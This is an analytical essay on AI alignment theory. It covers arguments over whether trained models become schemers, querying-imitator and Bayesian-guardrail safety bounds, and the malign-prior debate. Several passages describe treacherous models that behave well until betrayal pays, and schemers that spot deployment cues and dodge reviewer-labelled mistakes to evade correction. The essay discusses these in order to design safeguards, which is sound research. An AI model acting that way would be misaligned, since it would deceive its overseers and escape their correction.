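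Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They mainly object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. They describe a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so an astronomical number of functions fit the examples and give wrong answers everywhere else. If we counted these functions, we would expect the network to memorise the examples and fail on new problems, but real networks do generalise. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the assumption that every possibility is equally likely unless there is a reason to favour one.

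A bare count of functions is worthless, because a prefix code gives less weight to functions with longer descriptions. Many functions fill in the table of sums arbitrarily, but each is extremely long. Each example has 19,999 possible answers, so only one in 2^14,173 of these functions matches all 992 examples. A program for addition is far shorter than 14,173 bits, so after the examples it outweighs all the remaining arbitrary tables combined.

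A schemer does not have this disadvantage, because it works out the right answers in training, whereas an arbitrary table can only match them by luck. A commenter on the essay makes the related point that counting and simplicity are two versions of one argument. If the description of a rule leaves the goal open, every way of filling it in adds to the rule's total weight, just as the 2^50 variants of the proxy together weigh as much as one rule of 150 bits.

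Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument with a network that adds correctly on its training examples and answers with a constant everywhere else, which seems simpler than adding correctly everywhere. This rule usually takes more bits to describe, because its description has to specify which problems were in the training set, and listing 992 out of 100 million takes about 17,900 bits. A schemer needs a comparable test for whether misbehaviour would succeed, but that test could be much shorter, because training and real use may differ in ways that a capable model can recognise. A schemer also needs the ability to plan, which the intended behaviour may need anyway.

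Counting cannot determine the length of that test or of the intended goal. Belrose and Pope share Sterkenburg's objection that "simple" means little until someone specifies the language, and they argue that the known biases of neural networks count against scheming. They cite a bias towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. A commenter adds that scheming takes extra computation, because the model has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. On this basis, Belrose and Pope put the chance that future systems spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1% or less.

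Their argument supports much less confidence than that figure implies. Refuting an argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is unlikely, and their evidence about the biases of networks comes mostly from systems that could not have schemed. If a schemer did have a higher weight than the intended rule after training, ordinary feedback would not change the odds, because the schemer would avoid every disagreement it expected a reviewer to label.

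## When a single mistake is too many

The weighted vote's guarantee limits the number of mistakes but not their severity. A rule that behaves well until one important moment causes the learner to make only a single mistake, which the bound can allow. Developers can tolerate ten thousand clumsy replies to customers, but one of the ten thousand mistakes could be a payment that empties a company's account.

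### When correcting afterwards is enough

Christiano drew this distinction in a 2021 post, *Low-Stakes Alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system matters.

In a low-stakes situation with correct feedback, developers need only a mistake bound. A learner that makes at most 10,000 mistakes in a billion decisions averages at most one mistake per 100,000 decisions. Those mistakes could happen at any time, but in this situation the timing does not matter.

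A system is no longer in the low-stakes setting once a few of its decisions can do lasting harm. That includes harm to the correction process, for example if the system can alter its own training data. Developers can keep some systems in the low-stakes setting by restricting what they can do, such as by limiting daily payments.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, make a similar distinction between environments that restart and environments that don't. A driving program's environment restarts if the program gets a new car after every crash, but not if it has only one car. A sales representative who emails potential clients has no restarts either, because nobody can start over with a real client. According to Cohen and colleagues, all earlier theorems about imitation assumed restarts. Even with restarts, an imitator's errors could grow with the square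 of the number of steps, because one mistake can lead it into situations that the person it copies never faced.

### An imitator that asks before it errs

Cohen and colleagues designed a learner for environments that never restart. It copies a demonstrator, who is a person whose behaviour the developers trust. In each round, it either acts by itself or makes a query, in which case the demonstrator chooses the action. Each hypothesis is a possible description of the demonstrator and gives a probability to every action, and the target is the correct description. Each round has four steps:

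1. Update the weight of every hypothesis, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. Rank the hypotheses by weight. Keep a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. The developers choose α in advance.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives it, and take the action with that probability.
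4. Query with whatever probability is left over.

Suppose a system handles refund requests, and three hypotheses remain:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Pay the refund | Refuse | Empty the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With α = 0.05, the learner keeps A and B. It pays with probability 0.7, refuses with probability 0.1 and queries with probability 0.2. With α = 0.005, it also keeps C. The lowest probability for each action is then 0, so the learner always queries. A smaller α therefore makes the learner more cautious and increases the number of queries. C can cause a query, but it cannot empty the account while the learner keeps A or B.

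The learner is safe only while the target is in the kept set. Cohen and colleagues prove that the target stays there in every round with probability at least

1 - α/w(target).

When the demonstrator follows the target, the inverse of the target's weight does not rise on average. It starts at 1/w(target), so the chance that it ever exceeds 1/α is at most α/w(target). The kept set always includes every hypothesis with weight α or more, so the chance that the target is ever dropped is also at most α/w(target).

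They also limit the queries. If θ is the query probability in a round and A is the number of available actions, then

expected sum of θ³ over all rounds ≤ A × (24/w(target) + 12) / α³.

The sum is finite, so the query probability shrinks towards zero, but the number of queries can still grow without limit. If θ were 1/√t in round t, the cubes would add up to only about 2.6, but the learner would make about 2,000 queries in its first million rounds and would never stop querying.

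### How unlikely disasters stay unlikely

The demonstrator would take a given action with some probability p. While the target is in the kept set, the learner takes that action by itself with probability at most p. It also hands the choice to the demonstrator with probability θ, and the demonstrator then takes the action with probability p, so the total probability of the action is at most (1 + θ) × p. In the refund example with α = 0.05, if A is the target, the system refuses 12% of the time, compared with the demonstrator's 10%.

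The imitator therefore has zero probability of taking an action that the demonstrator would never take. Rare events are harder to control, because the factors of 1 + θ multiply from round to round. If the query probabilities added up to at most 10 over the system's lifetime, a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance under the demonstrator would have at most about a 1 in 45,000 chance under the imitator. But the theorem on queries does not limit that sum.

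Cohen and colleagues prove a general bound for any event B in the first t rounds. Let P be the probability of B when the demonstrator always acts, let s be the ceiling on the sum of cubes above, and define X = (t²s)^(1/3) and Y = X/(3P^(1/3)). The probability that B happens under the imitator while the target stays in the kept set is at most

(X / (3 (ln Y - ln ln(1 + Y))))³.

This bound approaches zero as P does, and it requires no assumption about how bad B could be. It does assume that the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

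But the bound falls extremely slowly as the demonstrator's probability of B shrinks. For a 20-bit target, two actions, 1,000 rounds and α set to a thousandth of w(target), X is about 3.9 × 10^13, and the bound drops below 1 only if that probability is less than about one in 10 to the power of 17 trillion. The theorem therefore gives no protection against events that a person would cause even once in the lifetime of the universe, and the guarantee is useful only for things the demonstrator would never do.

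### The price in queries

Since α must be below w(target), the upper bound on the sum of cubes is at least 24A/w(target)⁴. Cohen and colleagues describe the dependence as effectively quartic and call it a weakness of their approach. They do not know whether a better rate is possible.

| Learner | What its guarantee limits | Growth with description length L | For a 20-bit target |
|---|---|---|---|
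| Weighted vote | Mistakes | L | 20 |
| Best single hypothesis | Mistakes | 2^L | About 1 million |
| Querying imitator | Sum of cubed query probabilities | 2^(4L) or more | More than 10^24 |

The imitator did far better than its guarantee in the one simulation that Cohen and colleagues report. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each request, she decides on four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. She makes each choice at random with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the feature. With 12 combinations of client and feature, there are 3^12 = 531,441 hypotheses about her. A client quits once the recommendations look clearly unlike the client's own tastes.

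With α = 10^-14, the imitator made 487 ± 53 queries in 32,768 rounds, over 20 runs, and no client quit. Requests arrive in three-eighths of the rounds, so the agent handled about 4% of them herself. The imitator's estimates were still cautious after 1,000 rounds of one run. For one client and one combination of features, it used a probability of 0.11 when the true probability was 0.22, because some hypothesis in the kept set gave the lower figure.

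Assuming equal starting weights, the theorem bounds the sum of cubes for this run at about 2 × 10^50, but that sum cannot exceed the number of rounds. The good result comes from a problem in which each of the agent's choices gives evidence about many hypotheses at once, as in the coin tosses where single-hypothesis learners also do well.

### Why queries can scale with 1/w

In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the imitator, Christiano described a case in which no learner could do much better. There are N equally weighted hypotheses about a demonstrator who never acts at random, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one unknown decision, only the target predicts the safe action, and all the remaining false hypotheses predict the same catastrophic one. On each of the other decisions, one false hypothesis predicts an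 action other than the safe one, and all the other hypotheses predict the safe one.

In every round, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. The learner cannot tell whether that hypothesis is the target, so it has to query every time, which takes about N queries, or 1/w(target). The weighted vote would make at most one mistake on the same decisions, but that mistake would be the catastrophe. With N = 1,048,576, avoiding it takes up to about a million queries.

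Cohen agreed that the number of queries cannot grow more slowly than 1/w(target) in this case, but he found this preposterous as a description of early learning. If the learner's first observation is a paragraph of text, he expects at least half of the hypotheses that outweigh the target to have predicted something else. Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest beginning with a long run of consecutive queries as pre-training and treating the resulting weights as the new prior. If each demonstration doubled the target's weight, 990 of them would raise it from 2^-1,000 to 2^-10. The quartic term would fall from 2^4,000 to 2^40, about 10^12.

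This works only while the rivals keep making mistakes. Christiano replied that the fast phase must end if there are any treacherous hypotheses, which predict the demonstrator correctly until a wrong prediction would be advantageous. A competent one would err so rarely that ordinary demonstrations would almost never eliminate it. Cohen accepted that it might be hard to put his expectation into a theorem without assuming it. He estimated that the target's weight after the fast phase would be roughly its prior weight divided by that of the treacherous hypotheses.

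### An algorithm that pays for dangerous hypotheses only

In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, sketched an algorithm whose number of queries depends on that ratio. It assumes two possible actions and hypotheses that never act at random. It needs two numbers in advance: d, a lower limit on the prior weight of the target, and e, an upper limit on the total prior weight of dangerous hypotheses. The learner first discards every hypothesis with a weight below d. In each round, it adds up the prior weights of the remaining hypotheses separately for those that predict 0 and those that predict 1. If one total exceeds the other by more than e, or if all the remaining hypotheses agree, it takes the action with the larger total. Otherwise it queries.

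A lead of more than e means that the harmless hypotheses would have chosen the same action by themselves, because the dangerous ones do not have enough weight to produce such a lead. While the surviving weight is much larger than e, a query happens only when the two totals are nearly equal, so the answer eliminates about half of the weight. There can be only about log2(1/e) such queries. After that, each query still eliminates at least one hypothesis with a weight of d or more, which allows about e/d further queries. The total is roughly

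log2(1/e) + e/d.

In Christiano's example, nearly all of the weight belongs to dangerous hypotheses, so e/d is about N, as it should be. For a target of 1,000 bits, the formula gives these totals:

| Dangerous weight relative to the target's, e/d | Approximate number of queries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2^10 | 2,000 |
| 2^20 | 1 million |
| 2^100 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

As with the vote, the length of the target matters only through the logarithm. But when proxy rules outweigh the target by a factor of R, the vote makes at most log2(1 + R) further mistakes, while the querying learner can need about R queries. If R is 2^100, the vote makes at most about 100 further mistakes, but the querying learner can need about 2^100 queries, more than anyone could answer.

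The sketch assumes, as Kosoy states, that any prediction based only on harmless hypotheses is safe and that asking is safe too. A comment in the discussion points out a flaw in applying the first assumption to each decision separately. A sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action came from a different harmless hypothesis, just as two sensible plans can conflict when somebody follows half of each.

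Christiano accepted the query count for demonstrators who never act at random. If they do, he expected the number of queries to grow with the square of the ratio, so a ratio of 1,000 would mean about a million queries. He was also concerned about the computation needed to run many hypotheses in every round, since practical algorithms probably run one hypothesis most of the time. Another concern was what happens if many well-behaved systems pause to make queries at the same moment.

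### A hundred bits

The main disagreement was about the size of e/d. Christiano argued that if models are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising for the intended model to take 100 more bits to specify than an effective treacherous one. He thought it would be more surprising if the two lengths differed by only a tiny fraction of a per cent, unless a model's skills are very cleanly separate from its values. He put significant probability on a ratio of 2^100 or more.

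Cohen's best guess was that the difference is negative. A treacherous model has to compute what the demonstrator would do, and also when and how to depart from it. The part that predicts the demonstrator is itself a model, and Cohen thought it must be simpler than the whole.

Christiano answered that a part of a program can be longer than the program, since a short program is often the shortest way to produce a long text. Similarly, the shortest model of a person might be a program that searches for a good model of that person and then runs what it finds. If the search involves something that reasons and has goals, the shortest model could be treacherous even though it contains an honest model of the person. Christiano added that if Cohen's argument worked, developers could just use the simplest model, without a special algorithm. Cohen replied that this was his main view, and that he worked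 on the problem in case that view was wrong.

Cohen then made a different point, that a single treacherous model leads to only one query, however much it outweighs the target. The number of queries grows linearly only if there are many such models. Christiano replied that a 100-bit advantage allows about 2^100 of them, since one can add spare bits to the shortest one, and Cohen conceded this.

As with the variants of "agree with the user", the spare bits require more queries only if they change the predictions. Programs that differ only in padding make the same predictions, so a query that eliminates one eliminates them all.

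Neither of them offered a measurement, and a useful one would need to be very precise, because each bit of difference doubles the overhead. A 1% error in estimating the length of a 10,000-bit description is 100 bits, which is the whole range in dispute. Pre-training does not settle the matter either, because demonstrations on which two hypotheses agree do not change the ratio of their weights.

### Could the simplest predictors contain agents?

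*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out a stronger version of Christiano's position for Solomonoff's mixture, and credits the argument to him. The mixture ignores how long programs take to run. Suppose it has to predict what a particular person will type next. One program could simulate the person and their surroundings, and another could simulate the whole universe and pick out the typing. A third could simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and output the prediction themselves.

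The third program can be the shortest if the other universe has very simple laws. The post compares this to an imaginary version of Python in which every character has to be written ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is to put ordinary Python in a string and call a function that executes it. Short programs are often indirect in this way, but the third program relies on beings with aims of their own. Those beings would have a reason to predict our world accurately long enough to gain weight, and then to give a false prediction on a decision they care about.

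The post estimates how much information this takes. Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid simulation in which complex patterns develop, can be written in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Adding a starting pattern and a rule for reading the output brings the total to perhaps 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000. An honest program must also specify which part of the universe it is predicting. The post estimates that singling out an important decision made with the mixture takes a megabyte or more. The simulated beings can work out which decisions are worth influencing, so their program does not have to include this information.

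They can also concentrate on the worlds that matter to them. The post guesses that they would focus on one in a million to one in a billion universes, because only a few use a version of the mixture that gives them much weight, and that about one decision in a thousand is important enough. Multiplying these factors gives an advantage of about 30 to 40 bits. If this advantage carried over to e/d and the weight were spread over enough different hypotheses, it would mean 10^9 to 10^12 queries.

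There are several objections, and the post answers each of them:

- Beings in a simple universe would appear late and might not control any part of it that a short program reads. The post replies that honest programs also have to read their universe in a complicated way, and that the beings' program only has to be short compared with equally accurate rivals.
- Simulating our world accurately enough would cost the beings a great deal of computation, which they could spend on things they value. The post calls this an empirical question, since some universes may have far more computing power than others.
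- A predictor that turns against its users should be longer than one that doesn't. This is Cohen's argument again, and the reply is that nothing in the program specifies the betrayal. The beings arrive at it by reasoning, so it adds no length.
- Beings with different aims might cancel each other out. The post replies that because weight falls exponentially with length, a single simple universe may have most of the influence over any given decision.

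The numbers are guesses, but the reply about length seems logically right to me, since a short program can have very elaborate consequences.

However, it applies to a mixture that no computer can run. Hypotheses that must run quickly cannot simulate civilisations, and Cohen and colleagues suggest limiting their imitator to programs whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of their input. Christiano thought Cohen's view was clearly wrong for unlimited programs and probably wrong for smaller models too, but said the smaller case needed more careful thought.

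Kosoy proposed changing the prior to give a large, separate allowance to the part of a hypothesis that locates the observer in the world, which would remove the beings' advantage. Christiano worried that an attacker could exploit any remaining gap between the prior people write down and the one they should have used. Kosoy thought that most such gaps would affect the target and its rivals about equally.

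### Recent Bayesian guarantees

Later work keeps the cautious use of several hypotheses but applies it to judging whether an action is harmful. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) considers a set of theories about the world, one of which is true. By the same argument about inverse weights, the true theory's weight never falls below r × w(target), with probability at least 1 - r. The true probability of harm from an action is then at most

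the largest value, over all theories, of (current weight × predicted probability of harm), divided by r × w(target).

For a 20-bit target and r = 0.01, the divisor is about 10^-8. To certify that an action has less than a 1% chance of causing harm, the largest product must be below about 10^-10. A theory with weight 10^-9 that predicts certain harm would therefore block the action. For a 1,000-bit target, almost any theory that predicts harm would block it until the evidence had reduced that theory's weight to almost zero. The guarantee holds from the first round, but the caution again grows in proportion to 1/w(target).

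The paper also proves that the true theory stays in a set of leading theories if the membership threshold α is below r × w(target). The highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts is then at least the true probability, and a system can refuse to act whenever this upper bound is too high.

These results are about exact Bayesian calculation, which no large neural network performs. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues try to extend the approach to a trained network in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). LawZero, a nonprofit that develops AI intended to be safe by design, announced the work in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a framework for AI that makes honest predictions without goals of its own.

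The system, called Scientist AI, learns to estimate the Bayesian probability that a statement is true. Its training data presents most text as a report that somebody made a claim, and states only things like measurements and proofs as fact. This is meant to keep the network from imitating people or producing what they want to hear. Training also never rewards the network for what happens after someone uses its predictions. A separate guardrail uses the network to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the chance of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

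A network is dangerous, in the paper's sense, if using it behind this guardrail raises the odds of the harm by more than a chosen amount. The main theorem states that, at any step of training,

probability of a dangerous network ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous networks among randomly initialised networks with about the same training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share at any level of loss. The proof takes only a few lines because the theorem assumes that C is finite, and the theorem is useful only if C × R is small. Bengio and colleagues say that neither number can be computed in practice, and that testers could show R is large but could not certify that it is small.

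They justify a small R by arguing that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of networks made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^-20,000. They call this an illustration and do not assume independence in the theorem.

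But whether the errors are independent is the point in dispute. A share of 10^-20,000 corresponds to a description of about 66,000 bits, but a single rule such as "understate the risk whenever a reply makes the user more dependent" could produce all 10,000 errors and might take only 1,000 bits to add to an honest network. If random networks favour short rules, as experiments on small networks by Louis and his collaborators suggest, the share of dangerous ones could be far larger than the example implies. The appendix includes the caveat that the argument weakens if the harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss barely penalises.

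Bengio and colleagues also address the malign-prior argument. They say that a Bayesian posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being one. If such a model dominated, they argue, it would assign a high probability to the harm the agent would cause, which would make the guardrail more cautious. This reply works when a hypothesis accurately describes a dangerous agent. But in the malign-prior argument, the agent itself produces the hypothesis's predictions, and it would have a strong reason to report that the harm is unlikely.

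The paper also gives a simpler result that does not need the assumption about C. With enough computation, the network's answers approach the exact Bayesian answers, and the system is then safe if a guardrail using the exact answers would be. The safety of that exact guardrail is also an assumption, because many releases that each look acceptable could be harmful together.

The guardrail, like Kosoy's algorithm and the imitator, depends on having a safe alternative to acting. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and they say that situations where silence is risky need a separate analysis. A system that controls a power grid or treats a patient in an emergency may not have time to wait for the demonstrator.
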